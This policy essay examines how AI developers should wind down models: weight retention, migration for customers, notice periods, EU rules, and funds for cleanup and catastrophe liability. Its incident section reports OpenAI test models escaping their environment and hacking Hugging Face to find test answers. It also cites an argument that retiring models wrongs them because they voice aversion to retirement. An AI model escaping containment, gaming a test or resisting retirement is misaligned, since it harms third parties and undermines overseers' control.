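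Deleting a model also destroys evidence. Investigators can learn what a model did from its logs, but they need the model itself to test whether it would do the same thing again. Keeping the weights creates a privacy risk, however, because they can retain personal information from the training data. The textbook chapter recommends treating an archived model as carefully as raw personal data, including eventually deleting it, unless somebody has thoroughly checked it. That advice is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep weights for as long as a company exists.

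Transferring the model to another developer or a public body makes sense if it is still useful or if investigators need it. The recipient can confirm that it has the right file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file changes. A matching hash doesn't show whether the sender kept a copy, so the sender still has to delete its own. The recipient also needs the safety classifiers and people who know how to run them, and the highest bidder in a bankruptcy sale may have neither.

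The best default is probably to store the weights under guard for a fixed period, then delete them unless a regulator or court extends the period. If there is no money to guard them, deletion is safer than leaving them on a poorly protected server. A solvent developer could keep them longer at its own expense. Anthropic has reasons to do so beyond research and customer loyalty, including the speculative possibility that models have interests. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) goes further and argues that retiring models disrespects them, citing Claude models that express aversion to it. What a model writes about its own retirement is uncertain evidence of what, if anything, it experiences, but storing the weights at least allows the question to be revisited.

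A rule that applies only at deployment would miss the weights of models that are never released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, and a model too unsafe to release may need more protection than one already on the market. A developer's wind-down plan should therefore cover its unreleased models too.

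### Copies that nobody can recall

Deleting the weights ends a model only if the developer controls every copy. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model and stolen copies of a hosted one run without any contact with the developer, so the developer can't shut them down. Withdrawing the licence for future users wouldn't stop a criminal from using the model.

Hosting sites could use hashes to find and remove exact copies. But users often retrain or compress open models, and either change produces a new hash. ETSI acknowledges that some of its requirements for developers apply less well to open-source models. A ban on open-weight releases would prevent the problem for new models, but Anthropic and Nvidia oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

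If the developer of an open-weight model could recover its bond only once every copy was deleted, it would never get the money back. The law would need to define the developer's duty as a list of tasks it can finish. The developer could close its own hosted service in the usual way, take down the official download page, ask other hosting sites to remove the model, and warn known users about dangerous flaws. It could also fix the software it supplies with the model and pay someone to receive reports of problems for, say, three years.

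If a model's weights are stolen, the fund could pay to investigate the theft, replace any passwords the thief might have taken, and warn likely targets. It could also pay to test what the model can do without its safeguards, so that defenders know what to prepare for. These measures would limit the damage, but they wouldn't stop the thief from running the model. Money spent on protecting the weights beforehand would probably do more good.

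### What remains in the organisations that used the system

Even when every copy is gone, a system's past decisions can still affect people. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) defines the term as the social, institutional and technical remnants of a retired system, and divides them into six kinds. The paper doesn't discuss wind-down funds, so the last column below applies its categories to such a fund.

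| Kind of debris | What remains | How to check for it | What a wind-down fund could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Ask whether people the system never affected are still sceptical | Very little |
| Accountability | Problems that nobody is responsible for fixing | Ask the institution to name the person responsible | A named closure manager |
| Capability | Staff who have lost skills | Test whether they can do the work without the system | Little; retraining is mainly the customer's cost |
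| Data | Records containing the system's labels or scores | Trace where the records came from | Lists of past outputs, and help finding them |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the system still exists | Compare procedures before and after withdrawal | Guidance for customers |
| Equity | Identifiable people with unrepaired harm | Review unresolved complaints and claims | Preserving evidence, but not compensation |

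In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and the system treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. After the financial damage, youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments.

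Switching off the system repaired none of this. However, the inquiry also condemned the authority's own conduct, so the algorithm was only part of the cause. The system was also a risk-scoring tool in one tax office, whereas a frontier model has customers in many industries. The case shows that harm can continue after a system is shut down, but it is a poor guide to what closing a frontier model would cost.

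Frimpong's other case is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a hiring tool that rated applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, but Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have continued to judge applicants as it had. No independent account shows that they did, and Frimpong acknowledges that this part of the case is inference.

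Frimpong proposes a 13-step closing protocol to deal with debris, with documents for each step that an auditor can demand. The organisation signs a formal decision to withdraw the system and freezes the record of the system's outputs and what people did with them. It then compares the system's intended and actual use, reviews incidents and near misses, and checks its data for contamination. It also assesses its own routines, its staff's skills, and any lasting distrust or exclusion. Finally, it keeps appeals open, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carries out repairs, explains them to the public, and archives the lessons.

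A benefits office could follow the whole protocol, but an AI developer can't see most of its customers' routines. The developer could still freeze the records, review incidents, name a responsible officer, and give each customer a list of the model's outputs so the customer can check its own files.

Frimpong doubts that organisations would do this voluntarily, since the protocol would have them produce the evidence most likely to help people sue them. Frimpong looks to procurement contracts and licences to make them comply, along with some legal protection for candid reporting, as in aviation. A wind-down fund would add a financial reason to comply, because the developer would need the documents to get its money back. But it could tempt a developer to hide a fault discovered during closure if reporting it might cost the developer its bond. The law should make concealment a ground for forfeiture,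 and protect a developer from losing its bond merely because it reported a problem.

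## Keeping users served while they move to another system

A developer can shut down a model in a few days, but a customer that has built a product on it may need months to replace it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured part of this work by searching the public code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved programs off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. A program that only sends prompts to a model typically needed 6 new lines of code. One that uses the model as an agent or gives it tools needed 63, and one that has it look things up in a company's documents needed 155. Programs built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the customer's extra training doesn't carry over to a new base model.

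### What a customer has to do

A business first has to find every program that calls the old model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking aliases, routing rules and suppliers' products, since any of them might still point to that model.

The business then exports the data the developer holds for it, such as stored conversations, uploaded files and fine-tuning examples. It also adapts the tools around the model and rewrites its prompts, because wording that suits one model may work badly on another. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings the old ones had accepted, so changing the model's name in the code didn't restore service.

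Businesses often have to rewrite their prompts after testing them on a new model. At Tursio, a software company, engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then check that customers' existing work still produces correct results. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's first migration took a couple of months and that this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

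Ideally, the old model keeps running throughout the move. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, treat the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. A customer can save some of the old model's answers in advance, but needs the model itself to find out how it would have handled a new case.

Greenberg Traurig warns that validation procedures, promises to customers or sector rules may require a review before a company sends its work to a different model. A hospital that has validated one model for summarising patient notes would probably have to validate the replacement too, even if the new model scores higher on general tests.

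### Why exported data is not enough

An export gives customers a record of the model's outputs, but it doesn't let them reproduce the model's behaviour in another system. That behaviour comes mostly from the weights, which the developer keeps, and partly from the instructions and safety classifiers around them. Customers can fine-tune a different model on their old examples, but it will behave differently because it started with different weights.

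A model that is better overall can still be worse at particular jobs. Suppose an insurer tests two models on 1,000 past claims, and the old one gets 920 right and the new one 940. The new model may have corrected 70 of the old errors but mishandled 50 claims that the old one got right. Kim cites research by Xu and Wu, which found that overall scores hide such losses when customers change models.

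Many customers don't seem to look for them. Fewer than 5 percent of the changes Kim studied mentioned a set of tests. Some programs hid the loss of their model. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling turned the failure into a normal-looking reply.

### The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its own researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The government called Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

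Officials describe a longer negotiation. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and kept both models running until the Commerce Department's written order arrived later that afternoon.

The 90-minute deadline therefore applied to Anthropic, and customers heard nothing until later. The company's announcement was online by 9:01 pm that Friday, about an hour before Willison's script stopped getting answers. Even a customer who saw it immediately may have had little more than an hour to prepare.

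The order was a confidential letter telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model. Anthropic could do little for its customers while the order stood, whatever the order's legal basis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls this "a legally required withdrawal that the provider cannot fix".

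Anthropic's older models kept running, which reduced the disruption. Notion, a workplace software company, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), a copy of the company's service log, classifies the episode as a minor incident lasting 18 days and 19 hours. However, Anthropic had already scheduled two of these older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, for retirement on June 15, so customers still leaving them had one fewer model to move to.

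The two models came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1, and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited a little longer.

The returning Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic acknowledged that its new safety classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and sent them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that the model's performance had declined, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Businesses that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had good reason to retest it in July.

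### What customers lost

The best evidence on lost work shows little effect from the suspension of Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. In those three days, 82 percent of the first group's proposed code changes named Fable 5. During the suspension, less than 1 percent did, and 75 percent named Opus 4.8.

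Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. Yet the share of changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The programmers also proposed slightly more changes a day during the suspension (5.0) than before the launch (4.8).

These measures could easily miss a decline in quality, because programmers had approved their own changes in 95 percent of a sample of 2,019, and projects were already accepting more than nine in ten changes. The programmers had also used the model for only three days, which is too short to build a business around it, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a company loses a model it has used for a year.

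One customer claimed much greater harm. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its filing, but gives no dollar figure.

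That is a litigant's account, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the model was three days old and a close substitute was still available. Legion's competitors had also lost Fable 5. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model, but Nolan's report of his remark describes no specific harm.

A wind-down fund would have changed almost nothing in June, because Anthropic had the money to run Fable 5 but lacked permission. A plan might have helped more. If Anthropic had prepared a way to check nationality, US citizens and residents could have kept their access, though with less privacy. Legion's Canadian developers would still have lost theirs. Anthropic could also have used a plan to name a tested replacement for each model and tell customers in advance how their agents would stop.

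In a bankruptcy, Opus 4.8 might have gone offline on the same evening. Few customers have practised for a shutdown that sudden. In Kim's data, only about 8 percent of the moves that named a new model went to a different developer. Most customers took the successor offered by the company that had retired their old model, and they couldn't do that if the company had closed.

### GPT-4o and its users

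GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the app, then brought it back after users objected. The company later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models in its API, but app users had no such assurance.

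Users willing to write code could still reach a GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but it wasn't quite the same model they had used in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's, called chatgpt-4o-latest, on February 17. The newest dated version it still offers is from November 2024.

Users organised their protest under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. Wu settled the categories through several rounds of trial coding, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to screen out posts with too little content and label the rest by subject, by the user's reason for keeping GPT-4o and by what the user wanted done.

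Besides access, the posts covered how users worked with the model, how its behaviour had changed while it was still available, and how OpenAI had managed the retirement. Users' reasons for objecting included the relationship they had built up with the model over time, doubts that the replacement was good enough, and a belief that the decision was unreasonable. Wu concludes that, for users, a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily replace the old one.

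However, people who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use the protest hashtag, so the posts can't show what share of users suffered a loss. Wu also counted posts rather than people, and a few campaigners may have written many of them. The study is more useful as a list of what users can lose, most of which a downloaded chat history would not restore.

The loss can be more severe when the product is a companion. Wu summarises research by Banks (2024) on the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI. Some users saw it as software disappearing, while others experienced it as the loss or death of a person, metaphorically or literally. Wu also cites a 12-week study of 25 people by Skjuve and colleagues, which found that relationships with chatbots generally form gradually. A user who moves to another app may therefore have to build the relationship again, even if every old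 conversation is saved.

Keeping a companion app running indefinitely isn't necessarily kinder to its users than shutting it down. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some of what users missed may have been close to what OpenAI considered a fault. A wind-down plan for a companion app could instead guarantee a few months' notice, a readable copy of each user's conversations, and information about where to find human support. Character.ai's users would have needed all three if the company had found no buyer.

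### Notice periods and the time customers need

Customers often fail to use the notice they get. Kim estimates that 82 percent of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. In the unadjusted data, the typical move came 39 days late. Human reviewers judged that 40 percent of the late changes repaired something broken, so roughly a third of all moves were repairs to a failed service. Most of the other late changes were planned or were tidying up.

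The table gives the notice periods and shutdown dates from Kim's data, with the unadjusted share of customers' changes that came after shutdown.

| Model or service | Notice | Shutdown | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | April 20, 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | June 15, 2026 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | February 19, 2026 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | February 19, 2026 | 98% |
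| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | March 26, 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | December 6, 2024 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 days | August 26, 2026 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Earliest" date given at release, later postponed | June 1, 2026 | 47% |

Anthropic gave close to its minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring models, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which it gave more. OpenAI gave about six months' notice even for some preview models, far more than it promises for them. Google publishes the earliest date it might retire a generally available model and confirms the actual date later.

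Kim's adjusted estimates imply that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by about 60 percent, but in the table, two of the models with more than 100 days' notice have some of the worst figures. The clearest success is the Assistants API, a toolkit for building agents, which had a year's notice. Kim points out that customers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. The evidence for a year's notice is good but rests largely on this one case, and six months' notice is not clearly better than two months'.

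Sixty days would have been roughly enough for Tursio's first migration, but would have left a regulated customer little time to validate the result. Two weeks would be enough only for a team that had migrated before and had its tests ready. A fund that kept the old model running for three months after the developer failed would give most business customers a realistic chance to move.

A longer notice period won't help customers who never read the notice. Kim found cases in which customers first learned of a model's retirement from an error message, and suggests putting warnings in the model's responses, where the customer's software would receive them. A wind-down plan could also schedule brief outages during the notice period. An hour-long outage on an announced date would inconvenience customers, but it would reveal forgotten connections while the old model could still be restored. Hospitals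 and other sensitive users would need an exemption or a supervised test.

A bankruptcy could also leave more customers needing help than a planned retirement does. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can easily switch models. Developers typically announced a model's retirement 11 months after its release and stopped serving it at 16 months. By the announcement, a leading model's share of revenue had fallen to a fortieth of its peak.

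Most customers on that marketplace have therefore stopped using a model by the time its developer retires it. Those who remain are probably the slowest to move, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to include large companies with validated systems. An insolvent developer might have to shut down its newest model when usage is at its peak, so the plan has to cover customers who had no intention of leaving.

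### What EU law requires

The European Union regulates how customers leave cloud services. Its Data Act probably covers most hosted AI models, although legislators wrote it with ordinary cloud computing in mind. Under its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, a provider can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running until then. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch.

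The Act gives customers a right to their data but not to the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include the model's weights. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as raw computing power, must help customers get equivalent results from a new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces and machine-readable exports. A bank could therefore export every prompt and answer and still have to rebuild its system around another model.

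Banks have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs a documented and tested exit plan that allows for the supplier's failure. The firm must identify alternatives and work out how to transfer the service and data. Its contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service, and provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent.

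DORA comes closer to requiring a wind-down plan than the Data Act does, but it makes the customer do the planning and applies only to finance. Neither law requires a developer to set money aside. A contract may promise six months of continued service, but a bankrupt developer can't pay the cloud company to keep the service running, and the customer becomes one of its creditors. Sometimes a government steps in, as Britain's did when the cloud company UKCloud went into liquidation in 2022. A wind-down fund would reserve money to pay for the promised transition period.

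### Should customers pay for their own backups?

*The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, which the law firm Steptoe wrote after the June shutdown, advises against letting anything critical depend on a single model. This is a serious objection to a fund, because customers know which of their systems matter and can choose a second supplier or keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off. If a fund promised to keep every service running, some customers would stop preparing.

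Customers seem to overrate the usual precautions. About 3 percent of the changes Kim studied were in programs that already had a layer of software for switching between models. The layer made repairs smaller than in other complex programs, but 70 percent of the customers who had it still moved late. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement did no better the next time, although only 85 projects had been through more than one.

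Having every customer maintain a tested backup against a rare failure would also be expensive. If 10,000 businesses each spent $16,000 a year to keep a second model ready, they would spend $160 million a year in total, while the mixed fund in the earlier $300 million example would cost its developer $9.6 million a year. This comparison makes the fund look better than it is, because a backup also protects against outages, price rises and government orders, and customers relying on the fund would still have to pay for their own move. But only the developer, or whoever takes over from it, can keep the old model running while customers test a new one.

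The fund could reasonably pay for a fixed period of continued service, along with notices, exports and basic technical help, while business customers pay for their own new code, testing and validation. A firm that missed the deadline would bear the cost of doing so. Consumers can't be expected to maintain a second chatbot, and a small clinic may have no engineers, so the fund could reserve extra help for people and public services with no practical way to prepare.

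## Paying for cleanup after an AI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. This is the most useful case so far for estimating the cost of AI cleanup, because both companies have described what they had to do. OpenAI stayed solvent and its users kept their service, so the case helps estimate only the part of a wind-down fund that would pay for incidents.

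### Eleven days without a known source

The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point the company could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model it ran on.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* suggests that OpenAI found out almost by accident. On July 19 its staff were investigating a breach of their own systems. The next day, 11 days after the intrusion began, they asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials they had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

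Hugging Face had to do the urgent work itself. It closed the entry points, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and warned its users. It also had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial AI models it first tried for this refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team ran an open-weight model on its own servers. A wind-down plan could prevent the delay this caused by naming the responders in advance and arranging access to models they can use.

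Rebuilding was probably the largest job. Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The team struggled to tell harmful code from leftover test material, so it rebuilt any system it was unsure about. It might have rebuilt less if somebody had told it in the first week that the intruder was a runaway test.

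### What the investigation cost OpenAI

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours on its side of the investigation (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Its AI agents searched more than 7 billion logs. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts value that computing at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considers about $7 million a safe bet. The low figure assumes Nvidia's older Hopper chips at about $1.33 an hour, and the high figure assumes its newer Blackwell chips at $5 an hour.

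OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research budget, in which case it spent little extra cash. But the estimate leaves out staff, outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike, and everything Hugging Face spent.

A regulator doing the same work after a bankruptcy would pay more than OpenAI, which gets its computing at cost. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70 percent margin when it sells computing to customers. If that means costs are 30 percent of the price, the $7 million search would cost an outsider about $23 million, and the full range would be $13 million to $50 million. Renting chips directly should cost less than buying the work through OpenAI's API, but following the coal rule and budgeting for what an outsider would pay would still raise the estimate substantially.

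### Who paid Hugging Face

Neither company appears to have disclosed who paid Hugging Face's costs. Hugging Face most likely paid them itself, perhaps with help from an insurer. OpenAI's incident statement (2026) describes working with Hugging Face on forensics and giving its defenders access to OpenAI's models, but it does not describe any payment.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what its models had done and a large amount of computing power to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts the computing request at $100 million and reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27. The $100 million was for future defences, so it is a poor measure of what the damage cost.

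OpenAI pledged $1 billion to cyberdefence in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, starting in the United States, rather than reimbursement for victims.

A court may eventually clarify who is responsible. A public-interest law group has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to prevent another hack, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In the meantime, Ticong advises victims to record their labour and outside expenses from the first day (*Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*).

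### Which costs belong in the fund

| Type of cost | What it involved in July 2026 | Should a wind-down fund pay if the developer can't? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Searching logs at both companies | Yes |
| Containment | Closing entry points, cancelling credentials, locking away the prototype model | Yes |
| Notice to those affected | Warning Hugging Face's users and the owners of other services | Yes |
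| Repair of others' systems | Rebuilding a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Yes, up to a limit, and only to restore what was there |
| Compensation | No reported payment | No, this belongs to liability law |

Repair is the hardest of these to define. Hugging Face rebuilt damaged machines, but it also improved its alerts and tightened access to its clusters. The fund should pay to return a victim's systems to a safe working state, and the victim should pay for any improvements beyond that. In the earlier example, restoring the hospital's corrupted records from backups would count as cleanup.

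Notifying the owners of affected accounts costs little but is easily forgotten. OpenAI found in its review that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, plus a few more during other tests. Only someone with access to OpenAI's logs could have notified those owners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in late July that there could be more.

The fund would also need to cover internal tests. One of the models in the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a fund limited to deployed systems might not have covered the cleanup. A solvent developer should pay for cleanup itself. If the regulator has to use the fund because the developer is slow to pay, the developer should repay the fund within weeks. Otherwise, one incident could use up the money needed for a later closure.

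### If the developer had been insolvent or unknown

If OpenAI had been insolvent in July, Hugging Face could still have stopped the intrusion, because it did so without OpenAI's help. But nobody would have searched OpenAI's 7 billion logs or warned the other services, and the logs might have disappeared when the cloud bills went unpaid. In an insolvency, the first few million dollars of an incident reserve should therefore go to preserving the developer's records and hiring people to read them.

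A fund tied to one developer doesn't help while the source of an incident is unknown. During those 11 days, Hugging Face could not tell which developer's bond to claim against. If the agent had been running on a downloaded open-weight model, Hugging Face might never have found out.

Oil spills raise the same problem, because a slick can reach the shore before anyone knows which ship it came from. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress put into use after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, has drawn much of its money from a tax on oil. The Coast Guard can spend from it immediately, and the government then bills the spiller if it can identify one. People with claims normally have to seek payment from the spiller first, and may turn to the fund if the spiller doesn't settle within 90 days.

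An AI cleanup fund could be fairly small if it paid only for urgent work. Suppose five incidents a year each need $20 million, and the fund later recovers the full amount in four of them. It would spend $100 million and get $80 million back, losing $20 million a year. If five developers split that loss equally, each would pay $4 million a year, plus $20 million at the start so that the fund had cash while it waited for repayment.

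The main objection is that such a fund could become free insurance against hacking. Criminals use AI too, and a hacked company would have an incentive to blame an unknown model. Careful developers would then pay for crimes committed with somebody else's software. Requiring forensic evidence that an AI agent acted on its own would exclude some of these claims, but victims may need the money before that evidence can be gathered. The best compromise seems to be to limit each advance to a modest amount and require repayment if the claim proves wrong.

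A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what one of them can pay. It is modelled on the state associations that protect customers of failed US insurers. Damage caused by an insolvent developer would still be paid for, and the other developers would have a reason to watch it. The proposal would do little for a victim like Hugging Face, because the damage there was far from catastrophic and the shared liability begins only after somebody has identified the developer responsible.

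### Why a bond cannot cover a catastrophe

A bond works for closure because closure is certain and its cost is manageable. Suppose instead that an AI system could cause $100 billion of harm, and that expert estimates of the chance of this in any year range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected harm is then between $10 million and $1 billion a year. If tying up cash costs 8 percent a year, as assumed earlier, a $100 billion deposit would cost $8 billion a year, which is 8 times the expected harm at the highest estimate and 800 times at the lowest. Even at the highest estimate, there is a 60 percent chance that the money would sit unused for 50 years.

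Insurance ties up less capital because one pool of money can cover many separate risks, but this works only if the losses don't all happen together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company but can't price the failure of a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. The insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a press report cited by S&P Global.

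GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that catastrophic risks need purpose-built arrangements, possibly including special liability rules, government backstops, a mutual insurer owned by developers, and catastrophe bonds. Each spreads the loss over a different group of people.

### Liability in layers, as for nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, the owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor. With 94 reactors operating, these contributions could add about $14.9 billion, for a total of some $15.4 billion. The owners contribute only after an accident, so they can use the money until then.

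*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be liable whether or not it was at fault, and nobody else in the supply chain would be, which reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money. The law would cap the liability and require the developer to insure it.

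Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a liability cap helps developers less than it might seem to. Trout would set the cap well above that limit, so that victims could recover more than they would from the developer alone. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful; he expects they would reduce their activity instead. If only the developer is liable, a customer who deploys an agent recklessly would escape liability. Trout responds that customers have less control over the risk as models become more autonomous. This is persuasive for an agent that escapes a test, but less so when a customer has given an agent access to its payroll.

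The nuclear scheme's figures are harder to apply to AI. Raising $14.9 billion from five developers would require about $3 billion from each, and if two couldn't pay, the second layer would raise only about $9 billion. After a nuclear accident, most utilities still sell electricity, but an AI catastrophe could destroy investors' confidence in every developer just when payment was due. Developers would need to back their second-layer promises with security, which brings back part of the cost that the nuclear scheme avoids. The $200 billion figure is also about 13 times what the nuclear scheme could raise.

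### Government indemnity with fees based on risk

A government can promise to cover losses too large for any insurer and charge developers a fee for this. The nuclear programme did this badly because it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probability in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance that a run leads to a $100 billion disaster at 0.1 percent, the fee would be $100 million. If better safeguards persuaded them to halve that probability, the developer would save $50 million, so it would come out ahead as long as the safeguards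 cost less than that.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout's survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Honesty is the best strategy under this method if respondents expect most others to be honest. Trout would therefore make independent experts the large majority, exclude a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and fine anyone who colludes.

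These precautions may well produce honest answers, but they can't make the answers accurate. If honest experts' estimates range from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, the fee for the same training run could range from $10 million to $1 billion. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. A fee for extinction risk would still discourage risky training, but it would be a tax rather than insurance.

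The US Treasury regularly asks insurers what they would lose in an imaginary terrorist attack, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. An article in AI Frontiers proposes doing the same for AI disasters. The exercise could improve damage estimates and show which losses insurers have already taken on without noticing, but it wouldn't show how likely those losses are.

### A mutual insurer

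In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (September 2026) proposed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. They consider the courts too slow for this job and point out that most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

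Sharing losses through a mutual insurer gives developers a reason to inspect one another's test environments. Suppose five developers each contribute $200 million, giving the insurer $1 billion. If one of them causes a $500 million loss, it bears $100 million and its four rivals bear the rest. Those rivals would want to inspect its test environments beforehand, and they have engineers who would know what to look for.

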